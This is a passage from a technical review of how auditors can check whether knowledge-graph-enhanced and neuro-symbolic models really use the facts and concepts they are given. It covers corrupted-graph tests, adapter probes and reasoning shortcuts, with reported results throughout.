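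The learned corruption keeps 2.1 of the 3.8 accuracy points that the graph adds on CommonsenseQA, although its triples look as implausible as those from simple replacement. Most false graphs, however, ruin the benefit. The program learned from the model's own results which false labels keep the model accurate, and it may have found labels that are nonsense to people but useful to the network. Accuracy is therefore poor evidence that a model uses a relation in the sense its name suggests.

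An auditor could repeat the four simple corruptions without seeing any weights. The developer would only have to let the auditor replace the graph file and run the model.

### Music and film recommendations

Raman and colleagues ran the same test on two recommender systems, KGCN and RippleNet, which use a graph of facts about items to predict what a user will choose. They trained the systems on data from Last.FM, a music service, and MovieLens-20M, a collection of film ratings. They used only 20% of the usual music data and 40% of the film data, because a graph should help most when there is little data about users. They scored the systems by AUC, the percentage chance that a system ranks an item the user chose above one the user did not, so guessing scores 50.

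On films, the graph raised RippleNet's score from 91.3 to 97.5 and KGCN's to 96.6. Swapping relations left both scores unchanged to two decimal places. Rewiring lowered RippleNet's score to 93.4 but KGCN's only to 96.2. Deletion lowered both scores below 91.3, the score without a graph. The music results follow the same pattern, with RippleNet scoring 46.0 after deletion, which is worse than guessing.

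These systems need links but hardly use the labels on them. KGCN hardly needs the right links. When Raman and colleagues gave every item random neighbours, its score fell by 0.1 points on music and 0.4 on films. An auditor who tested KGCN only by deleting the graph would see the score collapse and wrongly conclude that the system relies on the facts in the graph. Replacing true facts with false ones is a much better test.

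In *KG4RecEval*, Zhang and Wang (2024) examined several more recent recommenders on four datasets. They found that removing, randomly distorting or reducing the knowledge does not necessarily lower accuracy, even for new users. Some systems may still depend on their graphs, but a developer cannot assume that a recommender uses the facts it receives.

### What people made of the paths

Raman and colleagues also asked three people to rate MHGRN's explanations for 30 questions that the model had answered correctly. The explanation for each answer option was the path with the highest attention. The raters scored each path from 0 to 1 on readability (whether it made sense) and usability (whether it was relevant to the question and the option).

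With the true graph, readability averaged 0.36 on both tests. With the learned corruption, it was 0.35 on CommonsenseQA and 0.20 on OpenBookQA. Usability was between 0.08 and 0.12 throughout. For a question about someone who wanted his cards to be more personal and chose not to print them, the true graph gave the path "print, antonym, handwritten", and the corrupted graph gave "print, not desires, handwritten". The model answered correctly with both graphs.

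The study is too small to support fine comparisons, and the raters often disagreed. Their Fleiss' kappa was 0.19, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The usability scores are low partly because the raters saw a path for every option, and a path to a wrong answer will rarely seem relevant. Still, the low readability with the true graph is a problem for anyone who offers these paths as explanations, because many of them did not make sense to people even when the facts were right. Readability also tests only plausibility, and the frozen-model experiments are better evidence about faithfulness.

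### A model that only counts

In *GNN is a Counter?*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2021) examined how the graph encoders use their input. They pruned KagNet, MHGRN and QA-GNN during training, removing weights the models could do without. In all three, this removed nearly all the weights that process the initial entity embeddings, and accuracy did not fall. These embeddings identify the concept each node stands for, so without them a graph encoder cannot tell "crab" from "classroom". In QA-GNN, the part that encodes relations and node types was much harder to prune.

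The Graph Soft Counter is a much simpler graph module. For each link, a small network takes as input the relation and whether each end belongs to the question, the option or neither, and outputs a number between 0 and 1. The module passes these numbers along the links and adds them up in two rounds. The total at the node for the question and option is the graph score, which the model adds to a score from the text encoder.

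Suppose "child" and "desk" both have an at-location link to "schoolroom", and only "desk" has one to "library". If each link is worth 0.2, "schoolroom" gains 0.4 and "library" gains 0.2. "Schoolroom" would still gain 0.4 if the graph linked it by the same relation to any other two concepts in the question, because the module's output depends only on how many links of each kind there are, not on which concepts they join.

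Wang and colleagues also tried a cruder version, a hard counter, which counts how often each combination of relation and node types occurs and feeds the counts to a small network. The table shows test accuracy with RoBERTa-large as the text encoder.

| Graph module | Trainable parameters | CommonsenseQA | OpenBookQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 68.7 | 64.8 |
| MHGRN | 547,000 | 71.1 | 66.9 |
| QA-GNN | 2,845,000 | 73.4 | 67.8 |
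| Hard counter (two steps) | – | 74.1 | – |
| Graph Soft Counter | 3,000 | 74.5 | 70.3 |

Wang and colleagues call the counter highly interpretable because anyone can print the value of every link and trace the total. They list the 30 kinds of link with the highest values and treat a higher value as a sign that a link is more important. The top nine all join two concepts in the question. But the question is the same for every option, so these links add almost the same amount to each option's score and can do little to decide between them. The printed values accurately show how the model computed a score, but the highest ones don't explain why it preferred one answer. Even in a model with 3,000 parameters, an auditor has to work out how a value affects the choice of answer before treating it as a reason for that choice.

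A counter does as well as QA-GNN, but this may only show that the tests require nothing more sophisticated than counting, not that QA-GNN itself counts. The pruning results are stronger evidence of counting because they come from the elaborate models themselves. Wang and colleagues conclude only that such modules may be doing something as simple as counting.

### Unused, misused or useful only in training

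On OpenBookQA, the graph seems to matter mostly during training. With the graph vector set to zero, MHGRN still scores 66.4%, which is 4.4 points above the model that never had a graph. Facts from the graph cannot explain this gain at test time. Training with a graph may have improved the text encoder or the final network. Chance could also explain some of the gain, because accuracy on this small test varies between training runs. In Feng and colleagues' experiments, RoBERTa-large without a graph had a standard deviation of 2.4 points.

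Tests on the frozen models cannot show whether the graph had to be true during training. That would require training one model on the real graph and another on a scrambled one. Without that comparison, researchers cannot rule out that the gain comes from the additional parameters. Roy and colleagues also raised this possibility about their own method.

On CommonsenseQA the graph matters at test time, and the model may be using it by counting links of each type. This would explain why swapping, replacing or deleting relations matters, since swaps and replacements change the counts and deletion leaves almost nothing to count. A program that learns which labels to change could make every triple absurd while keeping the counts in favour of the right options. The test's design probably also makes counting more effective. Its makers built the questions from ConceptNet's entities and the relations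 between them, so the number and kind of links may give away the intended answer. If so, the model has learned something about how people wrote the test but little about the subjects of its questions, such as children and classrooms.

All of these models are small by current standards. QA-GNN has about 360 million parameters. Even at the time, UnifiedQA, a language model with 11 billion parameters and no graph, beat it on CommonsenseQA's official test by 79.1% to 76.1%. Developers can now put graph facts as text in a large language model's prompt, and the percentages here do not carry over to that method.

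### Later attempts at faithful explanations

Chan and colleagues tried to teach models when to use the graph and which parts of it to use. They first computed whether the graph helped with each training question and which nodes or paths were useful. They then trained the model to predict these results and to direct its attention accordingly. Accuracy on CommonsenseQA rose by up to 2.76 points. The method gives attention a training target that it previously lacked, but higher accuracy does not show that the resulting explanations are faithful.

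Aglionby and Teufel (2022), in *Faithful Knowledge Graph Explanations in Commonsense Question Answering*, argue that nobody can extract a highly faithful graph explanation from a model that encodes the question and the graph separately. Such an explanation leaves out whatever the text encoder computed separately, so it is incomplete even if every path in it is right. They support the argument with an indirect measure of faithfulness and propose two changes to the architecture.

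Zhai and Zubiaga (2023), in *Towards Faithful Knowledge Graph Explanation Through Deep Alignment in Commonsense Question Answering*, measure the problem by removing the text encoder from the layers that combine text and graph. Their fidelity score, the same kind Towell and Shavlik used for extracted rules, compares the full model's answers with those of the reduced model. They then add a training loss that brings the two models' answer probabilities closer together, and report that this significantly raises fidelity. On OpenBookQA it also raised QA-GNN's accuracy from 70.4% to 80.0%, though MHGRN's fell slightly. Test accuracy on CommonsenseQA barely changed.

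A high fidelity score means that the graph part can reach the full model's answers without the text encoder. This removes one objection to graph explanations, but two models can give the same answer for different reasons, as Zhai and Zubiaga stress. A graph part that only counts links could also score well.

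## Facts trained into a language model's weights

Developers can also train a language model on the facts in a knowledge graph so that it does not have to look them up. Researchers use the term "parametric knowledge" for what a model can answer from its weights alone. An auditor may still be able to read the graph and the training program, but neither shows which facts the model learned. ERNIE and K-Adapter were trained on such facts in different ways, and later researchers tried to measure how much each model had learned.

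### ERNIE: entity vectors in the hidden layers

*ERNIE* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2019) starts with the language model BERT and a part of Wikidata, a public knowledge graph, with about 5 million entities and 24 million triples. It first uses a method called TransE to turn the graph into vectors, adjusting them until, for a true triple, the first entity's vector plus the relation's vector is close to the second entity's vector. ERNIE uses only the entity vectors, which have 100 numbers each and stay fixed while ERNIE trains.

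A program links the names in a sentence to Wikidata entities. Six layers process the text as usual, and six more combine each linked word's vector *w* with its entity's vector *e*:

*h* = σ(*W<sub>t</sub>w* + *W<sub>e</sub>e* + *b*)

The network then computes a new word vector and a new entity vector from *h* for the next layer. In the sentence "Bob Dylan wrote Blowin' in the Wind", the entity vector can supply the information that Blowin' in the Wind is a song and not a book.

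ERNIE's training adds a new exercise to BERT's usual ones, such as guessing hidden words. The program hides 15% of the links between words and entities and substitutes a random entity in another 5%, and the network has to pick the right entity from those in the sentence. An auditor can see from this objective that, in the Dylan example, the network only has to match each name to its vector, which it could do perfectly without learning who wrote the song. Training also changes BERT's own weights, so anything the network does learn is mixed in with what BERT had already learned.

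### K-Adapter: new layers beside a frozen model

In *K-Adapter*, Wang, Tang and colleagues (2020) criticise earlier methods for producing "entangled representations", which make it hard to study the effect of each kind of knowledge. They freeze the 355 million weights of the language model RoBERTa and train separate sets of layers, called adapters, with about 42 million weights each. Each adapter takes RoBERTa's hidden representations at three depths as input, and its output is joined to RoBERTa's.

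One adapter learns facts by predicting which of 430 relations holds between two marked entities in a sentence. It trains on 5.5 million Wikipedia sentences that other researchers had matched to Wikidata triples. A second adapter learns grammar by predicting which other word each word in a sentence depends on.

The factual adapter's training objective doesn't require it to store facts either. Given "Adam Smith was born in Kirkcaldy", it can answer "place of birth" from the words "born in" without storing Kirkcaldy. On a fill-in-the-blank test of facts from the same collection, K-Adapter got 29.1% right and plain RoBERTa got 27.1%. The large version of BERT, without any added knowledge, got 33.9%.

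Wang and colleagues also tested an adapter given no knowledge. On Open Entity, a test of identifying what type of thing a name refers to, plain RoBERTa scored 76.23, the model with this adapter 76.17, and the model with the factual adapter 77.53. (These are F1 scores, which combine the share of predictions that are right with the share of right answers found.) They conclude that the gain comes from knowledge, not the additional weights. But the grammar adapter, which was not trained on facts about the world, also helped. On TACRED, a test of identifying relations in text, it scored 71.96 and the factual adapter 71.89. Better results on such tasks therefore don't show that a model has absorbed the facts in its source graph.

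### A probe for absorbed facts

Hou, Fu and Sachan (2022), in *What Has Been Enhanced in my Knowledge-Enhanced Language Model?*, tried to find out which triples the two models had absorbed. They trained a simple classifier to predict triples from a model's vectors, before and after the injection, and compared the results. When they repeated this 100 times with different random seeds, the result was stable for only about 10% of the triples. Fill-in-the-blank tests, another possible method, require a handwritten sentence for each of several hundred relations.

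Their own probe is a small network that tries to turn each entity's vector in the original model into its vector in the enhanced one. In doing so, it can draw only on the entity itself and its neighbours in the graph. Its central layer computes a weighted sum of their old vectors:

*x*′<sub>i</sub> = σ( Σ<sub>j</sub> *a<sub>ij</sub>* *W* *x<sub>j</sub>* )

The weights *a<sub>ij</sub>* are positive and add up to 1 for each entity *i*. If mixing in some of Kirkcaldy's old vector helps to reproduce Adam Smith's new one, the link between them gets a high weight. Hou and colleagues count a triple as integrated if its weight is above 0.1. The triple for Adam Smith's birthplace has a weight of 0.108, so it counts as integrated, but it would not at a threshold of 0.11. They count an entity as forgotten if the weight on its own old vector is below 0.1.

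By this measure, K-Adapter integrated 28.86% of its triples, and Hou and colleagues report that ERNIE also integrated less than 30%. K-Adapter forgot 34.97% of its entities and ERNIE forgot 32.49%. K-Adapter's old information remains in the frozen weights, so removing the adapter would restore it.

K-Adapter did best on triples whose two entities have no other links, integrating 58.89% of them, compared with 24.00% of triples whose entities both have several links. The measurement method probably causes part of this difference. An entity's weights add up to 1, so at most nine of its neighbours can score above 0.1. A country with thousands of links will therefore appear poorly integrated, however much the model has learned about it.

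Dates fared worst. Hou and colleagues compared six relations with about the same number of training sentences each:

| Relation | Share integrated by K-Adapter |
|---|---|
| Part of | 17.25% |
| Place of birth | 10.95% |
| Located in (administrative area) | 6.13% |
| Country | 0.12% |
| Date of birth | under 0.01% |
| Date of death | under 0.01% |

The overall figure given with these is 10.09%, which matches the share of training sentences rather than triples, so the table can't be compared directly with the 28.86%. The figures for dates and places still differ greatly. Hou and colleagues suggest that language models represent time and numbers poorly. More training text might not help, since they found no correlation (−0.0055) between a triple's weight and the number of sentences that expressed it.

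They checked the probe in three ways. First, its verdicts were much more stable across repeated runs than the classifier's. Second, they retrained both models using only the knowledge that the probe had marked as integrated. K-Adapter kept about 10% of its sentences, and its Open Entity score went from 75.94 to 75.95. Training on the other 90% gave worse results, which is better evidence for the probe than the nearly unchanged score, because a model might do well on this task without most of the facts. Third, they removed the test questions linked to integrated knowledge. ERNIE's score on the remaining questions was 22.67 points lower, but K-Adapter's was only 0.35 points lower, so this check provides little evidence about K-Adapter.

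The probe's main limitation for an auditor is that it ignores the names and directions of relations. It can indicate that Adam Smith's vector has moved towards Kirkcaldy's, but not whether the model has learned that he was born there or that he died there.

### Random facts in place of correct ones

Fu, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting the Knowledge Injection Frameworks*, ran a simpler control. They fine-tuned (trained further on a particular task) five models, including ERNIE, that receive graph knowledge along with a text. In one version, they paired each text with facts about the entities it mentioned, and in another, with facts drawn at random from the same source. For some models, they also tried random numbers in place of facts. They ran each version five times, on 12 datasets in all. The table gives average F1 scores.

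| Model and task | No added knowledge | Matching facts | Random facts | Random numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERNIE, types of entity | 73.56 | 75.33 | 75.37 | 75.07 |
| K-BERT, medical terms | 92.5 | 94.00 | 93.89 | 93.79 |
| KeBioLM, disease names | 84.7 | 87.96 | 88.57 | – |
| LUKE, questions about a passage | 90.9 | 92.34 | 92.39 | 92.33 |

Facts that matched the sentence were no better than random ones, and the differences were generally within one point. An auditor could not explain why ERNIE scores higher than BERT by listing the facts that ERNIE received with each sentence.

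The experiment has two limits. First, each model was both fine-tuned and tested on the random facts, so it could learn to ignore them, whereas Raman and colleagues corrupted the graph only after training. Fu and colleagues therefore show that models can learn these tasks equally well without the right facts, but not that a model fine-tuned on the right facts ignores them. Second, the control covers only fine-tuning. ERNIE had already trained on the correct graph, and its advantage over BERT may come from that earlier stage, where Fu and colleagues accept that injecting facts has had some success.

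Correct facts did matter in another of their experiments. They added short triples to the text, such as (Grumpy Cat, cat, animal), and fine-tuned BERT to identify relations between entities. It scored 87.34 with correct triples and 83.43 with random ones, while plain BERT scored 84.89. They suspect that the larger graphs contain too much irrelevant detail for a model to use.

A higher score on a test of factual recall can also be misleading. In *The Effectiveness of Masked Language Modeling and Adapters for Factual Knowledge Injection* (2022), adapters trained on ConceptNet improved BERT's results on such a test, although only 5.7% of the concepts asked for had appeared as answers in the training triples. Most of the gain therefore can't come from recalling the supplied facts. The adapters may have learned the style of ConceptNet's statements, which the test shares.

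### What separate adapters make possible

Adapters still have an advantage over retraining the whole model. The original weights do not change, so deleting the adapter restores the original model exactly. An auditor can ask the same question with and without the adapter, and any difference in the answer must come from the adapter. Adapters for different sources can also be compared. *Adapters for Enhanced Modeling of Multilingual Knowledge and Text* (2022) used four adapters for different types of knowledge and combined them in proportions that depended on the task. The combination did better than one large adapter trained on everything.

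The best evidence that an adapter can hold particular facts comes from *A Storage-Retrieval Gap in Parametric Knowledge Graph Memory* (Pulici, Chu and colleagues, 2026). They trained a separate adapter for each of 150 films on that film's part of a knowledge graph. They used LoRA, which freezes a weight matrix *W*<sub>0</sub> and adds the product of two much smaller matrices, so that *W* = *W*<sub>0</sub> + *BA*. The model, Qwen3.5-2B, has about 2 billion weights and could answer almost no questions about these films beforehand. On questions about 30 of the films, it scored 0.300 with the film's own adapter, where 1 would mean that every answer matched exactly. It scored 0.017 with another film's adapter, the same as with no adapter. Unlike in the experiments by Fu and colleagues, the adapter had to be trained on the right facts to improve the score. The test can't rule out small effects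 of a wrong adapter, though, because the model had so little accuracy to lose.

If each film has its own adapter, deleting that adapter's file removes everything it added about the film. The underlying model still retains what it learned about the film elsewhere, and deleting a single triple would still require training a new adapter.

A record of the facts used to train an adapter also gives an auditor an incomplete description of what it does, because the training can change the model's answers to other questions. In *How Much Knowledge Can You Pack into a LoRA Adapter*, Pletenev, Marina and colleagues (2025) trained new facts into Llama-3.1-8B, a model with 8 billion weights, and then asked it 21,036 questions. The model learned up to 500 facts almost perfectly. But after it had learned just ten, the rate at which its knowledge of a fact got worse was 0.245, while the rate at which it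 improved was 0.021. In the ten-fact case, mixing in one fact the model already knew for each new one reduced the rate of worsening to 0.181.

Reading the adapter's weights would not reveal these changes. *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (2026) explains that each adapter weight affects the output through the frozen network, so its effect depends on weights outside the adapter. Comparing adapters does not help much either. Pulici and colleagues found that films with similar facts tended to have adapters with similar weights, but the most similar adapter did not contain the answers to questions about the film.

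K-Adapter's separation is also less complete in use than during injection. Wang and colleagues kept the adapters fixed and fine-tuned the rest of the combined model for each task, much as they would have fine-tuned RoBERTa alone. After that, removing the adapters no longer restores the original model, because fine-tuning has changed the rest of the network to work with them.

### A triple that the model does not reproduce

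Suppose a film's graph contains the invented triple (The Salt Road, directed by, Ana Ruiz), and a developer trains an adapter on it as Pulici and colleagues did. When an auditor asks who directed The Salt Road, the model could output the name of the film's writer instead. In Pulici and colleagues' study, only 25.0% of the adapters' answers matched exactly on questions that were not used in training and concerned relations with a single answer, such as the director or release year.

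*Training Language Models on the Knowledge Graph* (2024) distinguishes three possible causes of a wrong answer: the model never saw the fact, it saw the fact but did not memorise it, or it memorised false information. The auditor could try to separate them as follows:

1. **Read the training text.** If it contains the sentence about Ana Ruiz, the model did see the fact.
2. **Look for contradictions.** Another film called The Salt Road might have had a different director. Pulici and colleagues excluded films with shared titles, because adapters trained on several films at once often failed even on their own training questions.
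3. **Remove the adapter and ask again.** If the model still names the writer, the error may come from what it knew before.
4. **Put the triple in the prompt.** If the model now answers correctly, it understands the question and can use the fact when it is in front of it.
5. **Reword the question.** If another wording produces "Ana Ruiz", the adapter did store the fact, and the first question failed to retrieve it.

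If no wording of the question gets the model to state the fact, the auditor still can't tell whether the fact is missing from the weights or stored in a form that none of them retrieves. The triple in the graph file shows only what the developer tried to teach the model.

### Listing, locating and editing stored facts

The most ambitious attempts to list a model's knowledge do so by prompting the model. *Foundations of LLM Knowledge Materialization* (2025) describes a method called GPTKB, in which a program prompts a language model for triples about one starting entity, the engineer Vannevar Bush, and then repeats this for each new entity in the outputs. A run with GPT-4o-mini produced 101 million triples in 27 hours for $3,500, and stopped only because the researchers had limited it to ten rounds. For *GPTKB v1.5* (2025), Hu, Nguyen and colleagues spent $14,000 on a list of similar size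 from GPT-4.1. *GPTKB 2.0* (2026) adds a way to separate entities that share a name, and a website where people can inspect those decisions.

Such a list is readable, and making one doesn't require access to the weights. But *Enabling LLM Knowledge Analysis via Extensive Materialization* (2024) acknowledges that the results depend on the wording of the questions and give only a lower bound on the model's knowledge, so the model may still contain a fact whose triple is missing from the list. The list also doesn't show whether a fact came from the injected graph or from ordinary training text, since it may appear in both. Comparing lists made before and after an injection would give a better estimate of what the graph added, but would still miss facts that the questions did not retrieve.

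Experiments that vary an adapter's position give only a rough idea of where facts are stored. In *InfuserKI* (2024), adapters in the lower layers of a language model learned new medical facts better than adapters in the upper layers. This narrows the location to a group of about ten layers but does not identify the weights that encode a single triple.

Editing methods are meant to change a model's answer about a chosen fact without retraining the model from scratch. Pletenev and colleagues cite research that found a trade-off between accuracy, recall and hallucination in almost all the leading methods. An auditor can check whether an edit worked by asking the model about the fact in several wordings. Checking that the edit changed nothing else is much harder without a complete list of the facts stored in the model beforehand.

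## Logical rules applied to concepts the network learns for itself

Facts trained into weights are hard to audit because nobody can find where the network stores them. A neuro-symbolic predictor keeps its rules outside the weights. Its neural network turns an input, such as a photograph, into named concepts, and fixed logical rules turn those concepts into an answer. An outsider can read the rules and check that the answer follows from the concepts. But the network has to learn what each concept's name refers to, usually from only the correct final answers. A driving system can therefore confuse red lights with pedestrians and still stop correctly, because it has to stop for both.

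### How the rules act on the network

*Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (Marconato, Morettin and colleagues, 2026), an overview of this research, explains the design with a simplified driving task. The network takes an image from a dashboard camera and estimates the probability that it shows a red light and the probability that it shows a pedestrian. In its simplest form, the rule is to stop if and only if there is a red light or a pedestrian. The training images are labelled with the correct action but usually not with the concepts, because labelling every concept in every image is expensive.

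DeepProbLog, a programming language that combines neural networks with probabilistic logic, computes the probability of an action *y* for an image *x* by adding up the probabilities of all the concept combinations *c* that lead to it under the rules *K*:

*p*(*y* | *x*) = Σ<sub>c</sub> 1[*c* and *y* satisfy *K*] · *p*(*c* | *x*)

The bracket equals 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. Suppose the network gives "red light" a probability of 0.9 and "pedestrian" 0.2. A red light alone then has a probability of 0.72, a pedestrian alone 0.02 and both together 0.18, so the probability of stopping is 0.92. Training adjusts the network to make the correct action more probable. An action that the rules exclude gets a probability of zero, so the rules act as a hard constraint.

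Semantic loss uses the same sum only as a penalty during training. Here it would add −log 0.92 to the ordinary training loss. The network predicts the action itself, and nothing enforces the rules after training. The constraint is therefore soft, and the trained network might label the light red and still predict "drive on" as the action.

Logic Tensor Networks use fuzzy logic, in which a statement can be partly true. In the usual version, "red light or pedestrian" is true to the degree 0.9 + 0.2 − 0.9 × 0.2, which is again 0.92. Training raises the degree to which the rules hold. After training, the program takes the most likely concepts and picks the action that best satisfies the rules, though without DeepProbLog's guarantee. Fuzzy logic makes it harder to audit the rules by reading them, because two logically equivalent rules can turn into different formulas and so train the network differently.

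All three methods would have given the same result if the network had assigned 0.2 to "red light" and 0.9 to "pedestrian". The correct action is "stop" in both cases, so training does not favor the right assignment.

### Counting the wrong meanings

Suppose an image truly shows the combination of concepts *g*, such as a red light without a pedestrian, and the network reports the combination *α*(*g*). Let *β* be the function that applies the rules to a combination and returns the action. A remapping *α* that the network is able to learn is a reasoning shortcut if it changes at least one combination and still satisfies

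*β*(*α*(*g*)) = *β*(*g*) for every *g* in the training data.

The table shows the intended meanings and three shortcuts for the driving rule.

| What the image shows | Intended | Swapped | Merged | Scrambled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | Neither | Neither | Neither | Neither |
| Red light only | Red light | Pedestrian | Red light | Both |
| Pedestrian only | Pedestrian | Red light | Red light | Pedestrian |
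| Both | Both | Both | Red light | Red light |

Every column has "go" in the first row and "stop" in the other three. In the scrambled column, the network outputs "pedestrian" when exactly one of the two things is present, which is a concept nobody would look for.

Only one combination leads to "go", so the network has to classify an empty road correctly. Three combinations lead to "stop", and the network can classify each of them as any of the three without changing the answer. This allows 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 mappings, of which 26 are unintended. All 27 produce every correct answer, however many examples of each of the four combinations the training data contains.

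Marconato, Teso and Passerini (2023), in *Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning Shortcuts*, give the general formula for data that contain every combination. If *S<sub>y</sub>* is the set of combinations that lead to the answer *y*, the number of remappings that fit, including the intended one, is

Π<sub>y</sub> |*S<sub>y</sub>*|<sup>|*S<sub>y</sub>*|</sup>

The result is 1 only if each answer follows from a single combination. A rule that output 2 for a red light, 1 for a pedestrian and 3 for both would meet this condition, because the concepts could be read off the answer. Safety rules rarely meet it, because they are meant to prescribe the same action in many different situations. The number of remappings that fit also grows very quickly. If the task is to say whether three bits contain an odd number of ones, each answer follows from four combinations, and 4<sup>4</sup> × 4<sup>4</sup> = 65,536 remappings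 fit.

The formula covers only networks that always output the same combination of concepts for the same situation. A network can also split its probability, for example equally between "red light only" and "pedestrian only". If the image determines the concepts and the concepts determine the answer, all such mixtures in DeepProbLog and semantic loss are made up of the remappings that the formula counts. Under those conditions, a task with no shortcuts among these remappings has no mixed shortcuts either.

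### Restricting the network

The figure of 27 applies when each concept output can depend on everything in the image. If the "red light" output can depend only on whether there is a red light, and the "pedestrian" output only on whether there is a pedestrian, then each output can be right, reversed, always on or always off, which gives 16 pairs. An empty road must produce "go", so neither output may be on when its object is absent. A red light alone must produce "stop", so the "red light" output must come on, and the same argument applies to "pedestrian", which leaves only the pair with the intended meanings.

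Researchers call this restriction disentanglement. It is easy to impose when the input is two images of digits, because the same network can process each image separately. In a street scene, the developer first has to isolate the objects. Few datasets include object outlines, and automatic object detectors make mistakes. A pedestrian detector has usually been trained on labelled pedestrians too, so someone still had to do the labelling.

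The restriction also depends on varied data. If every "stop" image showed both a red light and a pedestrian, three of the 16 pairs would fit, and in two of those three, one output would never come on.

### Accuracy on answers and on concepts

In *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal*, Marconato, Vergari and colleagues (2023) measured how often shortcuts occur in practice. They trained all three kinds of predictor on the three-bit task and on adding two handwritten digits, with every combination in the training data. For each method, they collected 30 models that fitted the data almost perfectly. On the three-bit task, the network received the bits themselves as input and only had to copy them, yet every model learned a shortcut. On addition, shortcuts affected 96.7% of the DeepProbLog models, 82.9% of those with semantic loss and all the Logic Tensor Networks. With disentanglement,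 no model learned a shortcut on either task.

Disentanglement failed when the training data left out most combinations. A small example from the 2026 overview shows why. If the only training examples are 4 + 5 = 9 and 3 + 2 = 5, a network can read the 4 as a 3, the 5 as a 6, the 3 as a 1 and the 2 as a 4, and both sums will still be right. Adding the examples 5 + 5 = 10 and 5 + 3 = 8 leaves only the correct reading. The experiment used a larger version of this problem, with 16 of the 100 possible pairs of digits. Both digits were even in half of these pairs and odd in the other half. *Right for the Right Reasons* (Andolfi and Giunchiglia, 2025) reports 49 shortcuts in this task.

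Marconato, Vergari and colleagues also tested DeepProbLog on BDD-OIA, which contains about 22,500 frames from real driving. The rules connect 21 yes-or-no concepts to four actions: moving forward, stopping, turning left and turning right. The table gives F1 scores on test data, where 100 is perfect.

| Task and method | Answers | Concepts |
|---|---|---|
| Digits, DeepProbLog | 85.1 | 0.1 |
| Digits, semantic loss | 99.3 | 0.2 |
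| Digits, Logic Tensor Networks | 98.1 | 0.3 |
| Driving, DeepProbLog | 71.4 | 39.4 |
| Driving, DeepProbLog with concept labels | 68.2 | 60.5 |
| Driving, concepts learned from labels alone | 64.8 | 60.3 |

Random guessing would get about a tenth of the digits right, so concept scores close to zero mean that the networks had learned wrong meanings and used them consistently. An auditor who saw only the semantic-loss models' answers would have approved the models.

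The driving results are harder to interpret. The answers are far from perfect, so these models have not reached the optimum that the theory describes. Even a network trained directly on the concept labels scores only 60.3 on concepts, partly because some labels are wrong. In many images, annotators marked the concepts needed for a left turn as absent. The fairest comparison is between 39.4 and 60.3, a gap of about 21 points. For some actions, DeepProbLog also output the same combination of concepts whatever the image showed, which is direct evidence of shortcuts.

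Adding concept labels lowered the score for answers from 71.4 to 68.2. A developer who chose between the two models by that score would therefore pick the one without concept labels, even though its concepts were worse.

### When the rules change

Keeping the rules separate lets a developer rewrite them without retraining the network. Suppose the developer puts the driving network into an ambulance, which may pass red lights in an emergency but must still stop for pedestrians. With the merged meanings in the earlier table, the network classifies every pedestrian as a red light, so the ambulance drives on. Of the 27 remappings that were perfect under the old rule, 15 make the ambulance drive on in at least one situation with a pedestrian, and only four give the right action in every situation.

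Further training can spread the error. Marconato and colleagues describe a network that already confuses pedestrians with red lights and then learns a new rule about stop signs. Stopping is correct for all three, so the network may also start classifying stop signs as red lights.

Explanations are wrong even under the original rule. When the car stops for a pedestrian, the predictor can give "red light" as the reason. That variable did determine the decision, but its label is wrong. An intervention would not reveal the error. The rule is fixed, so if an auditor switches "pedestrian" on by hand, the car stops under all 27 remappings. To find the error, the auditor would have to compare the reported concepts with what the images show.

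Formal verification has the same weakness. It uses automated reasoning to prove that a system has a certain property, such as "the ambulance always stops when there is a pedestrian". The proof needs a mathematical definition of a pedestrian, and the only one available is the network's own output. A mathematically correct proof therefore shows only that the ambulance stops whenever the "pedestrian" output is on, not that it stops for actual pedestrians. The proven property holds for all 27 remappings, including the 15 that endanger people.

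### Four causes

The number of shortcuts for any task is

Σ<sub>α</sub> 1[*β*(*α*(*g*)) = *β*(*g*) for every *g* in the data] − 1

where the sum runs over all the remappings the network can learn. The 2023 experiments and the 2026 overview derive the same four causes from this formula:

- **The rules** determine *β*, and so how many combinations lead to the same answer.
- **The training data** determine which combinations *g* the network has to get right.
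- **The training objective** determines what counts as success. The formula above requires only correct answers, but developers can add other conditions.
- **The architecture** determines which remappings the network can learn.

Every remedy acts on at least one of these. The table shows how many remappings remain in the red-light example, including the intended one.

| Remedy | Remappings left | What it requires |
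|---|---|---|
| None | 27 | – |
| Concept labels for one "stop" combination | 9 | Annotators |
| Concept labels for two "stop" combinations | 3 | More annotation |
| Reconstruction of the image | 6 | A second network |
| Reconstruction and labels for one combination | 2 | Both of these |
| Training on the ambulance rule as well | 4 | Answers for a second task |
| Disentanglement | 1 | Isolated objects |

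### What the remedies cost

Labelling the concepts is the most direct remedy. In the example, labelling images of a pedestrian without a red light settles how the network reports that combination, but leaves three choices for each of the other two, so there are still 3 × 3 = 9 ways to report them. Marconato and colleagues calculate that the labelling needed to remove all shortcuts grows in proportion to the number of combinations. With 21 yes-or-no concepts, there are about two million combinations, although the rules exclude some. Developers can have a large pre-trained model supply the labels, but it will get some of them wrong. Labels also don't solve the separate problem of leakage, in which a concept's value carries information beyond what its name describes.

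In the digit experiment with 16 pairs, labels alone helped little. The concept score stayed at 0.1 for DeepProbLog, fell from 0.3 to 0.2 for Logic Tensor Networks, and rose from 0.2 to 21.5 with semantic loss. Marconato and colleagues then added an entropy penalty, which encourages the network to use all the concept values about equally often. Labels and the penalty together raised the concept score to 88.0 for DeepProbLog and 98.6 for Logic Tensor Networks. With semantic loss, the score never exceeded 61.5 under any combination of remedies, probably because the method's separate output for the answer gives the network more freedom.

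With prototypes, the developer labels only a few examples of each concept, and the network classifies new inputs by their distance from those examples. Andolfi and Giunchiglia prove that this removes as many shortcuts as full labelling if the concepts form separate clusters in the network's internal representation. That condition may not hold for concepts that usually appear together or vary a lot in appearance. According to *Soft Symbol Grounding for Prototypical Concepts* (2026), such methods also need a new handmade training loss for each task.

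Training on several tasks at once has the same effect as joining their rules with "and". In another digit experiment, models that learned only to add scored 0.0 or close to it on concepts, and models that learned only to multiply scored between 37.6 and 78.1. Models that learned both scored at least 98.3. This approach requires correct answers for every task, and the tasks have to complement each other. Even addition and multiplication together need more varied examples than the overview gives. It claims that sums and products for the pairs 4, 5 and 3, 2 leave only the correct reading of the digits, but swapping 4 and 5 changes neither their sum nor their product.

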